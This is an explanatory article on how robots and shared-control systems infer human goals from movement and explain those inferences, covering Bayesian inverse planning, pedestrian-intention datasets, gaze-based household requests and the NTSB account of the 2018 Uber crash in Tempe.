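# Inferring human intent from behaviour in robots and multi-agent systems, and explaining the inference to users

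## What it means to infer a person's intent and to explain the inference

Intent inference means working out from a person's behaviour what they are trying to achieve. Robots, vehicles and software agents that work among people need to do this to some degree, because people rarely state everything they want. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2024), a review of the field, gives the example of a robot that welds car parts as a worker sets them down. The robot could wait for a command or until the parts are in place, but it would be a far better partner if it could tell which stage of the assembly the team should be on and where the worker will put the next part. Explaining such an inference means telling somebody which goal the system has inferred, how certain the inference is, or what led to it.

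Most of the difficulties arise even in a small case, such as a person using a joystick to steer a robot arm mounted on their wheelchair. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) lists feeding, grooming and fetching objects among the uses of such arms, which can let a person with quadriplegia drink from a cup independently. In this example, a cup, a bottle and a box of tissues are on the table, and the user pushes the joystick forward and slightly left for half a second. Only the cup and the tissues are roughly in that direction, so the user could want either, but the arm has to start helping now to save the user any effort.

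The robot helps by adding its own movement to the user's, which engineers call shared control or shared autonomy. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula: the command sent to the motors is (1 − α) times the user's command plus α times the robot's, where α is between 0 and 1 and increases with the robot's confidence in its guess. The user can ease off when the guess is right, but if the robot wrongly guesses that the user wants the tissues, the arm drifts toward them while the user pulls toward the cup.

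### Intent, goals, plans and movements

Intent is what a person is committed to bringing about. The emphasis on commitment comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), even a person's strongest desire may not be an intention, because a desire need not commit anyone to act. An intention controls conduct, and people tend to keep it without reconsidering it. It is also a partial plan, which they fill in as circumstances change. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned these ideas into a formal theory for artificial agents by stating when an agent may drop a goal. Their theory also distinguishes foreseen side effects from intentions. For example, a user who knows that a robot arm will nudge the tissue box on its way to the cup does not necessarily intend to move the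 tissues.

A system can model intent at several levels, such as the object the user reaches for, the drink, or the whole lunch. A goal is one concrete candidate at the chosen level, such as this particular cup. A plan is the set of actions that leads to the goal, and an action is a step within it, such as closing the gripper. These labels are relative. In an example from *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, a review of the area, going to the bakery is an action for someone who wants bread and a goal for someone just leaving the house. The same review warns that researchers define "intent" in very different ways, and that in language processing "intent recognition" usually means classifying a sentence. Goal recognition is a narrower term for computing how probable each goal is, given the actions so far. It requires less than plan recognition, because identifying the plan also identifies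 the goal, while Masters and Vered point out in *What's the Context?* that identifying the goal does not always identify the plan.

Inferring intent differs from forecasting motion because nobody can observe intent directly to check the inference, whereas a forecast of where the hand will be in half a second can be checked half a second later. If the arm ends up holding the tissues, the user may have wanted them, or may have wanted the cup and got tired of fighting the arm. Hoffman and colleagues note that researchers mostly treat task success as a proxy for a correct inference, but in shared control the robot's own help affects the outcome, which makes success less reliable evidence. People also adapt to the robot, so an inference that was right a minute ago may no longer be right.

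Even an accurate record of someone's actions can leave their intent uncertain. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, imagines someone who gets a gun and then goes to a bank. Kautz's theory selects the fewest plans that cover the observations, so the conclusion is robbery, which explains both steps with a single plan. But a hunter who cashes a cheque on the way to the woods would take the same steps.

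### The common form of the problem

Most systems start with a set of candidate goals, G, and a series of observations, o₁ to oₜ, and compute a probability b(g) = P(g | o₁, …, oₜ) for each goal g in G. Together, these probabilities are the system's belief. After the first push of the stick, the belief might be 0.45 for the tissues, 0.40 for the cup and 0.15 for the bottle. If the user then steers right, toward the cup, the system updates the probabilities, usually by Bayes' rule. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021), b(g) = 1 means that the robot is completely convinced that g is the user's goal. This belief is a quantity in software, separate from anything the user believes, such as that the cup is full.

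The probabilities must sum to one, so the list of candidates matters. If the user wants a spoon that is not on the list, the system divides the probability among the cup, the bottle and the tissues, and may give one of them a very high probability. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) therefore treats making the list as a separate problem, to be solved before choosing a goal from it and turning that goal into motion. Some systems have no list and spread the probability over every point the robot can reach.

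Whether the person is addressing the observer also matters. A joystick user is giving the robot instructions, however rough, while a pedestrian at the kerb is usually just walking. Kautz calls cases like the pedestrian's "keyhole" recognition and contrasts them with "intended" recognition, where the observer can assume that people choose their actions to make their purpose clear. Masters and Vered found that keyhole recognition is the default assumption in the literature, and they add deception, where the person tries to mislead the observer.

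### Two families of method

One family of methods assumes that people act to achieve goals. The system works out what a person would probably do to pursue each possible goal, such as reaching for a cup or a bottle, and favours the goal that best explains the actual behaviour. In an assembly system by Zanchettin and Rocco, one of those that Hoffman and colleagues review, the software generates a hand path with as little curvature as possible to each target and compares its direction with that of the worker's hand. According to Hoffman and colleagues, such methods need only modest computing power and are easy to interpret because the designer specifies the probabilities that connect evidence to goals. Versions that follow a task over time also link the inference to the robot's choice of what to do next. However, if the designer models behaviour poorly or misjudges how common each goal is, those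 errors carry over into the inference. People also act from habit and impulse, which these models tend to leave out. Hoffman and colleagues also judge the basic forms of these methods to be less accurate than neural networks.

The other family learns a mapping from recorded behaviour to goals. Tsitos and colleagues, also in the review, collected 400 reaches toward four object positions, tracked the wrist, and trained several standard methods to identify the target. Linear regression and support vector machines did better than naive Bayes and decision trees. A person can read a decision tree step by step, but linear regression is also fairly easy to interpret, so the result gives little support to the idea that more accurate methods must be harder to understand. Neural networks need fewer explicit assumptions, can capture more complicated relations, and don't require the designer to choose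 which features to measure. However, Hoffman and colleagues note that they need a lot of data, which is hard to collect about people in specialised settings, and that large networks are difficult or impossible to interpret. The review leaves out driving and mostly covers three years of research up to 2023, so its comparison predates the current language and vision models.

Some designs combine goal inference with motion forecasting. Le and colleagues infer the person's goal by inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates what a person values from recorded behaviour. They then pass that goal to a neural network that forecasts how the body will move.

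The field drew on both psychology and computing from the start. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, presented BELIEVER, a theory of how human observers infer an actor's goal and organise the actions they see into a plan. Programs of the 1980s matched actions against libraries of known plans, and Kautz gave that work a logical foundation. According to Masters and Vered, three groups independently had the idea of generating plans on demand from a model of the domain around 2009: Baker and colleagues, Ramírez and Geffner, and Pattison and Long. Baker's group, from cognitive science, worked on a Bayesian theory of mind, a model of how people attribute goals and beliefs to one another. Neural recognisers followed; *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* lists one from 2015 and another, GRNet, from 2023. Hoffman and colleagues think the field has lost some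 of its earlier scope. The belief–desire–intention programs of the 1990s, which drew on Bratman, tried to represent false beliefs, long-term aims and conditional intentions, whereas most current systems for human–robot collaboration pick one of a few goals, positions or strategies.

### What there is to explain, and to whom

A wheelchair user steering a robot arm with a joystick cannot see which object the arm has inferred they want. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces two failures to this. If the arm has correctly inferred that the user wants the tissues, it may take the shortest path, which could just as well lead to the cup, so the unsure user keeps steering when they could let go. If the arm has inferred the wrong object, the same ambiguity hides the mistake until the arm is well off course. The unnecessary steering is a mild case of under-reliance (rejecting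 a correct prediction), while letting the mistaken arm continue is over-reliance (accepting a wrong one).

An explanation could help with either, but which explanation is useful depends on who receives it. The person whose intent the system infers already knows the right answer, and mainly needs to see the guess early enough to correct it. An operator who acts on a prediction about somebody else doesn't know the right answer, and needs to know how strong the evidence is. For example, when a screen in an automated car warns that a pedestrian is about to cross, the safety driver has perhaps a second to decide whether to brake. An engineer debugging the car, or an investigator after a collision, has the logs and plenty of time, and wants to know what would have changed the prediction. These roles can overlap, as they do for the wheelchair user, who is both the operator and the person whose intent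 is in question.

The simplest option for any of them is to display the inferred goal. Belsare and colleagues tried two displays. One drew a box around the most likely object, and the other marked every candidate with its confidence score. In their user study, the fuller display did not consistently improve coordination or trust. Both displays show what the system has inferred but not why. A readable model can supply the reason, because a person can follow its actual computation. For example, a small decision tree might infer that the goal is the cup because the stick points within twenty degrees of it and the gripper is open and empty. A black-box model, such as a large neural network, is a learned model whose internal computation gives a person no usable reason for its output. Designers who use one can add an after-the-fact explanation, which a separate step produces after the model makes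 its prediction.

Such a reason can sound sensible and still be wrong. For example, a network might learn to answer "tissues" whenever the tissue box is nearest the camera, while the explanation step gives the user's steering to the left as the reason. The user did steer left, but that had nothing to do with the prediction. A faithful explanation names what actually drove the prediction. An engineer given the unfaithful one would try to fix the joystick code. Hoffman and colleagues call methods that reason from purposeful action interpretable, and they are for someone who can read a table of conditional probabilities, but a person using a joystick needs someone to translate the table first.

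Revealing what a robot thinks a person wants differs from announcing the robot's own plan. A delivery robot that flashes an arrow before it turns is announcing a plan, and people nearby can only adapt to it. The wheelchair arm has no goal of its own to announce, but it can reveal its belief about the user's goal, which the user can contradict. Liu and colleagues use this distinction to separate their work from earlier research on legible motion, which is motion chosen so that an onlooker can tell early which goal it serves. The two are easy to confuse in traffic. A car that visibly slows down shows the pedestrian what it will do, but not whether it expects the pedestrian to cross.

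*Integrating intention-based systems in human-robot interaction* (2023) reviewed 59 studies and found that trust in robots that act on inferred intentions was "not well studied". Trust is also a poor substitute for good decisions about when to accept a robot's guesses. Suppose a robot arm guesses the user's intent correctly on eight reaches out of ten, and the user accepts five of the correct guesses and one of the two wrong ones. An explanation that persuades the user to accept all ten removes three cases of under-reliance and adds one of over-reliance. If that additional mistake spills hot tea on the user, the harm outweighs the benefit. A better explanation would raise acceptance of correct guesses and lower acceptance of wrong ones, and an experiment can detect this only if it counts the two separately.

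## Deciding which intents to infer and what evidence to collect

Before choosing a model, designers have to decide what kind of intent the system may infer, what it will observe, and what will count as the right answer when its guesses are scored. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later, since more data cannot make up for a goal that is missing from the goals the system can infer.

### The level of intent

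How specific the inferred intent should be depends on what the system will do with it. A robot arm that only steers toward objects needs to infer which object the user wants, such as a cup. If the arm also closes its own gripper, it needs to infer where to grip the cup, such as by the handle or the rim. GUIDER, a system that infers what someone operating a robot from a distance wants to reach, originally predicted objects. When Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) tested it on recordings from a real arm, they added a mode that predicts grasp regions, the places where a two-finger gripper could take hold. An arm that fetches things before the user asks for them would need to infer the whole task, such as making tea.

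Broader intents tend to last longer. A user who finds the cup dirty and reaches for a glass has changed the object but still wants a drink. A system that tracks objects has to detect the change. If it assumes a constant goal, it can keep predicting the cup because it still treats all the earlier movements as evidence for it. *GUIDER 2.0* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to detect such switches from the last three seconds of motion. When recent motion supports another target, the system then gives less weight to the one it previously rated most likely. The network detected 99.1% of switches in arm movements within half a second, but this test used simulated data in which a language model had picked each new target. On 20 recordings from a real arm, the updated system settled on the correct grasp earlier than the original in 65% of cases, and was 1.73 seconds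 earlier on average across all 20. The detector also has to avoid false alarms, which would make the robot switch its help back and forth between two objects.

### Fixed and open lists of goals

The simplest option is to fix the list of possible intents in advance. In Koley, Greenberg and colleagues' *HINT-Blimp* (2026), a person sends a small helium blimp to one of eight known places by pushing it or telling it which way to go. The software keeps a few hypotheses for every place, so one misleading push cannot permanently rule out the right place. It also recovers quickly from a bad start. In simulations, it needed 1.88 interactions on average when it began with 40% of the probability on the place farthest from the right one, against 1.75 when it began with equal probabilities. But it has no hypotheses for places outside the list, so it could not infer a ninth destination however often the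 person pushed the blimp.

*Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes GUIDER, a system that does not rely on a predefined list of intents. GUIDER first infers where the operator is driving the robot, then what the operator wants to pick up. To infer the destination, it divides a floor map into five-centimetre squares and scores each one. Squares around isolated objects start with higher scores than open floor. GUIDER then uses the robot's current velocity to project its position 5, 10 and 30 seconds ahead. It raises the scores around each projected position, and raises them further if that position is near an object. The square with the highest score is the predicted destination.

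When the robot arrives, its arm spends about 35 seconds scanning the scene. Image models identify the objects that stand out, and geometric tests lower the scores of those the gripper could not hold. As the operator moves the arm, the software updates the probability that each object is the intended target, using the gripper's distance, speed and acceleration.

So GUIDER does use a list, but it builds it on the spot. In the version that Kenny and colleagues tested, the list then stays the same until the next scan. A designer can no longer forget to include the spoon, but the cameras may still miss it.

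In the journal version of the same paper, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) tested GUIDER with 20 people in 100 simulated trials. They measured stability, the share of the remaining time that a prediction stays correct after the system has settled on it. GUIDER's median stability was 100% in every task. A comparison method scored about 60% and 63% in two driving tasks, and GUIDER's advantage was largest when the operator changed direction.

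The test on a real arm was much smaller, with one operator and 20 grasping steps. The correct target was always among the candidates, and GUIDER settled on it after 3.7 seconds on average, 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. The lead was this long largely because manual control was slow. The operator could see the scene only through video and took 23 to 96 seconds to attempt each grasp. Small, similar objects were the hardest. In one step with three tea bags, the prediction was correct for only 67.4% of the remaining time. Kenny and colleagues ran GUIDER on the recordings afterwards, so the robot gave no help and the operator never had to deal with a wrong prediction.

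Language models can also generate the list of candidate intents. In Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues' *IntentVLM* (2026), one model takes a video as input and generates possible intentions in ordinary words. The system keeps five, and a second model selects the one that best fits the video. "Heat water for tea" can therefore be a candidate even if nobody entered it in advance.

The selecting model answered 85% of test questions correctly, compared with 78% for people, but this is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark supplied five possible answers, including the right one. When the models had to come up with the answers themselves, they scored only about 19 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, while a smaller model that answered directly, without the extra training, scored almost 20. Word overlap is a harsh test, since "make tea" and "prepare a hot drink" have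 no words in common, but the two-stage method also scored lower on similarity in meaning, with 35 against 41. The second model cannot choose an intention that the first one failed to propose, so generating candidates reduces the problem of missing goals without removing it.

A fixed list of intents is reasonable for a blimp with eight destinations, while an open list suits a kitchen where the objects change daily. With either, designers can include a "none of these" hypothesis in the calculation.

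### Which evidence to collect

*A Review of Human Intention Recognition Frameworks in Industrial Collaborative Robotics* (2025) divides the evidence into physical cues such as gestures, physiological cues such as the electrical activity of muscles, and contextual cues such as the stage of a task. One system in the review, by Zou and colleagues, uses a glove with six motion sensors and simple thresholds for how far each finger bends. It recognised 12 handover gestures with 99.6% accuracy, and it works even when something would block a camera's view, but the worker has to wear the glove and use the agreed gestures. Cao and colleagues used a camera to follow the assembly of a gearbox. Their system identified the worker's action from body posture only 40% of the time, partly because many actions look alike, but it recognised the parts very reliably. In this kind of work, the object someone is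 holding may be better evidence of the next step than their movements.

HINT-Blimp treats each push as partial evidence, so no single cue has to identify the goal. For every hypothesis, the software takes the cosine of the angle between the direction the blimp moved and the direction the hypothesis predicts. The cosine is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The software averages it over the push to get c, then multiplies the hypothesis's weight by exp(κc), where κ determines how much one push counts. A spoken "go right" similarly favours goals on the blimp's right without excluding the rest.

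This matters when people have good reasons not to aim straight at the goal. In one of Koley and colleagues' examples, only the person knows that an obstacle blocks the direct route to the second goal. The person pushes the blimp toward the first goal and then says "go right", and the blimp curves around the obstacle to the second. If the software had treated the push as a complete command, the blimp would have gone to the wrong place.

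Five participants guided a blimp toward goals in 300 trials, 100 each with pushes only, voice only, and both. With both, the blimp reached the right goal within five interactions in 86% of trials, while voice alone failed in 37%. A push carried more information than a spoken direction, and nearly half of the successful push-only trials needed only one push. But to correct a bad push, the person had to walk over to the blimp. All five participants ended up pushing first and then speaking. The software also accepts pointing gestures, but the trials did not test them.

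Gaze can help when the words are vague, as in "could you bring me that one?" *HEIR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 17 people asking a household robot for help, recorded in 300 sessions totalling 38.56 hours. The participants wore glasses that filmed their view and tracked their eyes, and they phrased the requests themselves. An operator who could see the whole scene controlled the robot.

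Zhang and colleagues then tested how well Gemma-4-31B, a model that accepts text and images, could infer what each person wanted. It located the objects correctly 20.5% of the time from the words alone, 54.9% with the robot's view added, 71.1% with the user's view as well, and 77.7% when the images also showed where the user was looking.

People often look near the middle of their field of view, so the last step might have helped simply by directing the model to the centre of the picture. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the measured gaze with the centre of the view. Accuracy was 71.4%, hardly better than with no gaze information, so measuring gaze added about six percentage points. Measuring gaze made less difference to predicting the plan, meaning the order in which the robot should drive and handle things. The model predicted the whole plan correctly 72.4% of the time without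 gaze, 75.1% with the centre of the view and 78.1% with measured gaze, so using the centre gave about half of the benefit.

Even the six points may be an overestimate. The participants were attending to the relevant objects as they made their requests, which people at home may do less consistently. The annotators who decided what each participant meant also used the gaze recordings, so their labels partly depended on the evidence being tested.

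A record of earlier requests was almost as useful for planning as gaze, and it needs no eye tracker. When the model received its own guesses about the previous requests in a session, its plans were right 81.1% of the time, up from 76.2%. The full robot system was still unreliable, completing only 5 of 27 requests, because errors in perception, planning and movement added up.

Adding sensors also makes a system more intrusive. Rahimi and colleagues warn that continuous video monitoring may feel like surveillance, so a designer has reason to check whether less intrusive evidence, such as the history of requests, would be enough.

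### What counts as the true intent

Laboratory studies often assign people a goal, so researchers don't have to work out what they really wanted. The blimp's destination was chosen at random in each trial, and Kenny and colleagues gave their operator a list of steps. But people with an assigned goal have little reason to hesitate or change their minds, as they would in daily life.

Outside the laboratory, designers can try to identify a person's intent by asking them, waiting to see what they do, or having observers judge it. Asking is the most direct method, but it interrupts the task and is impractical for a car passing many pedestrians at the kerb. Waiting works when the person completes the action, such as picking up a cup, but not when something stops them. Observers can label any video, but they also have to infer the intent.

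Two widely used collections of driving videos show how much the definition of intent matters. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 clips. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) introduced the larger Pedestrian Intention Estimation dataset in *PIE*. Both datasets record whether each pedestrian crossed in front of the car, but they label intention differently, as Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) explain in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*. For PIE, people watched the clips and judged whether the pedestrian wanted to cross, and the researchers averaged their answers. JAAD's annotators labelled bystanders who did not interact with the car or seemed irrelevant as "no intention", and everyone else as "intention". Rasouli and Kotseruba considered JAAD's intention labels too biased to use in their experiments.

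According to York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page, 519 pedestrians intended to cross and did, 894 intended to cross and did not, and 429 did not intend to. Of those who seemed to want to cross, 63% did not do so in front of the car, and many may have been waiting for it to pass. If designers use later behaviour as the label for intent, all 894 will be labelled as not intending to cross. That may be fine for a car that only has to decide whether to brake now, but its explanation should then be "she will probably wait", because the model was not trained to predict whether the pedestrian wants to cross.

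The counts also depend on where researchers set the cut-offs. When Rasouli and Kotseruba divided the averaged judgements into three equal bands, 1,285 pedestrians were classed as intending to cross, 329 as not intending to, and 220 as in between.

The two labels, crossing and intention, are difficult to predict for different reasons. Rasouli and Kotseruba tested the PedFormer network on both, using average precision, a score with a maximum of 1. For crossing, it scored 0.95 when the car was stationary and only 0.16 when the car was going faster than 30 km/h. For intention, it fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. Part of the drop for crossing is due to how rarely people cross in front of a fast car, since average precision tends to fall when positive cases are scarce. But the pattern also makes sense because an approaching car can stop someone from crossing without changing where they want to go.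 When trained on both labels together, the network got both right in 63% of samples, only crossing right in 22.6%, and only intention right in 10.9%.

Researchers still use the word "intention" for both. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) describes its task as predicting crossing intention, but its network, one of many trained on JAAD and PIE, predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. *PSI* (2021), which introduces another pedestrian dataset, says that most datasets also mix up a general plan to cross the road with an intention to step out now. Someone walking toward a crossing 50 metres away has the plan but is no immediate concern to the driver. Observers with these different meanings in mind can disagree about the same clip even if they read the pedestrian's behaviour the same way.

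### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the car's software predicted her path.

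The software first classified each object and then combined its past positions with a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could still predict from their speed and direction that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

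| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
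| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

By the time the software made the last of these predictions, the car could no longer steer around her. The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to prevent sudden stops after false alarms. It began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

According to an earlier NTSB document quoted by Fortune (2019), "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report is more precise, since the software could in principle have predicted the crossing from the woman's movement. The missing goal, the unstable classification and the lost history together prevented it from doing so. Uber's staff were familiar with jaywalking. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for it, and test drivers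 told investigators they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one contributing factor. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk that the software would fail to classify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk or predict their path.

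Uber then changed the software so that a pedestrian's possible goals included crossing away from a crosswalk. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and removed the one-second delay before braking. When the company simulated the crash with a later version, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. Because that version also classified her correctly, the simulation cannot show how much of the improvement came from adding the missing goal.

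## Inferring goals by assuming that people act with a purpose

A system needs a rule for turning a person's movements into a probability for each candidate goal. One common rule assumes that people usually take fairly efficient routes to what they want, so the system looks for a goal that would make the observed actions good choices. Researchers call this inverse planning because it reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and looks for good actions.

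*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed the method as an account of how people understand one another. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) showed that a computer could infer goals in much the same way with ordinary planning software.

### How the update works

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal g after the observations o is proportional to a prior times a likelihood:

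P(g | o) ∝ P(g) × P(o | g)

The prior, P(g), is the probability of the goal before the person moved. The likelihood, P(o | g), is the probability that someone who wanted g would move in this way, and it depends on the assumption that people act efficiently. In a Boltzmann model, the probability that the person takes a particular path to g is proportional to exp(−β × cost). The cost might be distance, time or effort, and β (beta) measures how efficient the person is. If β is 0, cost makes no difference and the person moves at random. If β is 1, a path that costs one unit more than another is 37% as likely. If β is very large, the person almost always takes the path with the lowest cost.

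The observations cover only the beginning of the path, so the calculation has to allow for every path to g that begins this way. Ramírez and Geffner simplify this by counting only the cheapest one, since costlier paths add little when β is large. Its cost is what the person has already spent plus the cheapest way to finish. To get a probability, the calculation divides by the total for all paths from the start to g, which the cheapest path again represents. Dividing one exponential by another subtracts their costs, which gives:

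P(g | o) ∝ P(g) × exp(−β × extra cost)

extra cost = cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to g − cheapest cost from the start to g

The extra cost is the size of the detour the person has already made, assuming they want g. It is zero when their movement so far lies on an optimal route to g.

Suppose the table is a grid and the hand moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, at a cost of 1 per step. The hand starts at (0, 0) and takes three steps right and one up, to (3, 1). The three goals have equal priors.

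| Goal | Position | Cost so far | Cheapest remaining | Cheapest from start | Extra cost | Probability, β = 0.5 | Probability, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | (7, 3) | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Bottle | (8, −2) | 4 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Tissues | (1, 11) | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0.09 | under 0.01 |

With β at 0.5, the exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum, 1.50, gives the probabilities. With β at 2, the same four steps make the cup almost certain. The hand's movement is the same in both cases, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the assumption that this person rarely wastes a step.

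In shared control, that assumption can determine whether the user or the robot steers. The assistive arm of Liu and colleagues uses a Boltzmann model of this kind, in which the user is rewarded for getting closer to the goal and penalised for effort. In one of their settings, the robot takes extra control only when its top goal has a probability above 0.6, and the amount rises linearly to a maximum at a probability of 1. A probability of 0.67 would give the robot about 16% of the extra control available, and 0.98 would give it about 95%, before an adjustment for distance. If a designer sets β too high, the arm therefore takes over after four steps.

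β also determines how much the priors matter. Suppose the user picks up the bottle three times as often as either of the other objects. With β at 0.5, the bottle narrowly overtakes the cup, at 0.49 to 0.45. With β at 2, the cup still gets 0.95.

Published versions of the rule differ in detail. Ramírez and Geffner compare the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan that does not, and they apply a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) to the difference instead of an exponential. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), proposed the simpler extra cost used here. They proved that, for finding routes on a map, this extra cost equals Ramírez and Geffner's difference unless every lowest-cost route to the goal includes the observed movements. On maps of connected rooms, their version ran roughly 4 to 12 times faster.

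Considering only the length of the shortest route ignores how many good routes there are. There are 120 shortest routes from the start to the cup, and only 15 of them begin with these four steps, but the formula treats the steps as exactly what someone who wanted the cup would do. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this limitation and call their rule an approximation.

The plan costs also have to be accurate. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's tests, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and the program had to infer the word from a tenth of the agent's actions. With a planner that found the lowest-cost plans, the program always included the right word among the most likely ones, although on average six words tied for first place and each problem took about 20 minutes. With a planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the program took 53 seconds and never included the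 right word.

### Several explanations for a detour

A detour is evidence against a goal, but it can have other explanations. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns round and runs back. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and set off for her next destination. They built a model for each explanation. In the simplest, the goal never changes, so only a low β can account for a detour. In the second, the person may switch goals after any step, with a fixed probability. In the third, the person may stop somewhere on the way to the goal.

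Baker and colleagues tested the models on 16 people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes toward one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The model with switching goals matched their ratings best, with β at 2 and a 25% chance of a switch after each step. A rule based only on the dot's latest move matched the ratings less well.

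The participants also considered what the dot had not done. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to one of the goals. When the dot went around the wall instead, people rated that goal less likely than they did when the wall was solid. The extra-cost formula gives the same result, because the gap lowers the lowest possible cost from the start to that goal while the dot's path stays the same.

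The choice of model also limits what an explanation can convey. If the wheelchair user steers toward the tissues, then changes their mind and turns toward the cup, an explanation based on the fixed-goal model could only describe the user as inefficient.

The maze study measured how people judge a goal, not how they move. It supports the idea that explanations in terms of sensible routes will feel natural, but it can't show how efficient real reaching is. Its account of human judgement also has exceptions. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* discusses experiments by Berkovitz in which people often recognised the goals of very inefficient motions quickly, and took longer with efficient ones. This suggests that people do more than compare a movement with the best route.

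### When the behaviour fits no goal

Now suppose the person wants a spoon at (0, −6), which is not on the list, and moves the hand four steps straight down to (0, −4). The extra costs are 8 for the cup, 4 for the bottle and 8 for the tissues. All three are poor explanations, and the hand has already gone two rows past the bottle. But the bottle is the least bad of the three, so the formula gives it a probability of 0.79 with β at 0.5 and more than 0.99 with β at 2.

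The formula makes this mistake because it only compares the goals with one another. The cost so far is the same for all of them, so it cancels out when the probabilities are made to sum to one. Masters and Sardina proved a related result, that the ranking of the goals depends only on where the person started and where they are now. This helps in airport security, one of their examples, because the system can work out in advance which gate is most likely from each point in the terminal. But ignoring the path taken also means that the cup would still get 0.67 if the hand had wandered for 14 steps before arriving at (3, 1).

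With the logistic version, wandering can even increase the confidence. The cup gets 0.56 after the direct movement and 0.66 after the 14 steps. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) addresses this kind of problem by measuring how inefficient the behaviour is and using a formula that adjusts the confidence to match. According to *Expecting the unexpected*, standard methods give counter-intuitive results even when someone is only slightly inefficient, although the effect may not be noticeable until the behaviour is much less efficient.

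Another remedy is to add a "none of these" hypothesis. This requires the actual probability of each step, so that a poor fit to every listed goal counts as evidence for "none of these". For a listed goal, the probability of a step is exp(−β × the extra cost of that step), divided by the sum of this expression over all four possible steps. Under "none of these", each step has a probability of one quarter. With a prior of 0.1 for "none of these" and 0.3 for each object, and with β at 2, the four steps toward the spoon raise the probability of "none of these" to 0.97, and the four steps toward the cup reduce it to 0.02.

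With β at 0.5, however, the steps toward the spoon raise the probability of "none of these" only to 0.26, and the bottle leads with 0.62. If a model treats missteps as common, almost any path is compatible with a listed goal, so the model rarely detects that a goal is missing. The "none of these" hypothesis is also crude because it assumes random movement, and someone who wants a spoon does not move at random. If the spoon were just behind the cup, every step toward it would also be a good step toward the cup, and "none of these" would lose probability until the hand went past the cup.

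### Estimating beta during the movement

Instead of choosing one value of β in advance, the system can estimate it from the person's behaviour. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone flying around a person on foot. The system considers several values of β and updates a belief over them after every step. When the possible destinations are uncertain too, it updates both together:

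new b(g, β) ∝ P(step | g, β) × old b(g, β)

High values of β gain probability when the person moves efficiently toward a listed goal, because they predict those steps best. When the steps fit no listed goal, low values gain probability and the predictions spread out. In the grid example, if β is initially equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 2, the probability that β = 0 is 0.75 after four steps toward the spoon. The table compares this approach with the others.

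| Method | After four steps toward the cup | After four steps toward the spoon |
|---|---|---|
| Extra-cost formula, β = 0.5 | Cup 0.67 | Bottle 0.79 |
| Extra-cost formula, β = 2 | Cup 0.98 | Bottle over 0.99 |
| Step by step, β = 2, with "none of these" | Cup 0.96 | None of these 0.97 |
| Step by step, β estimated | Cup 0.81 | Bottle 0.46 |

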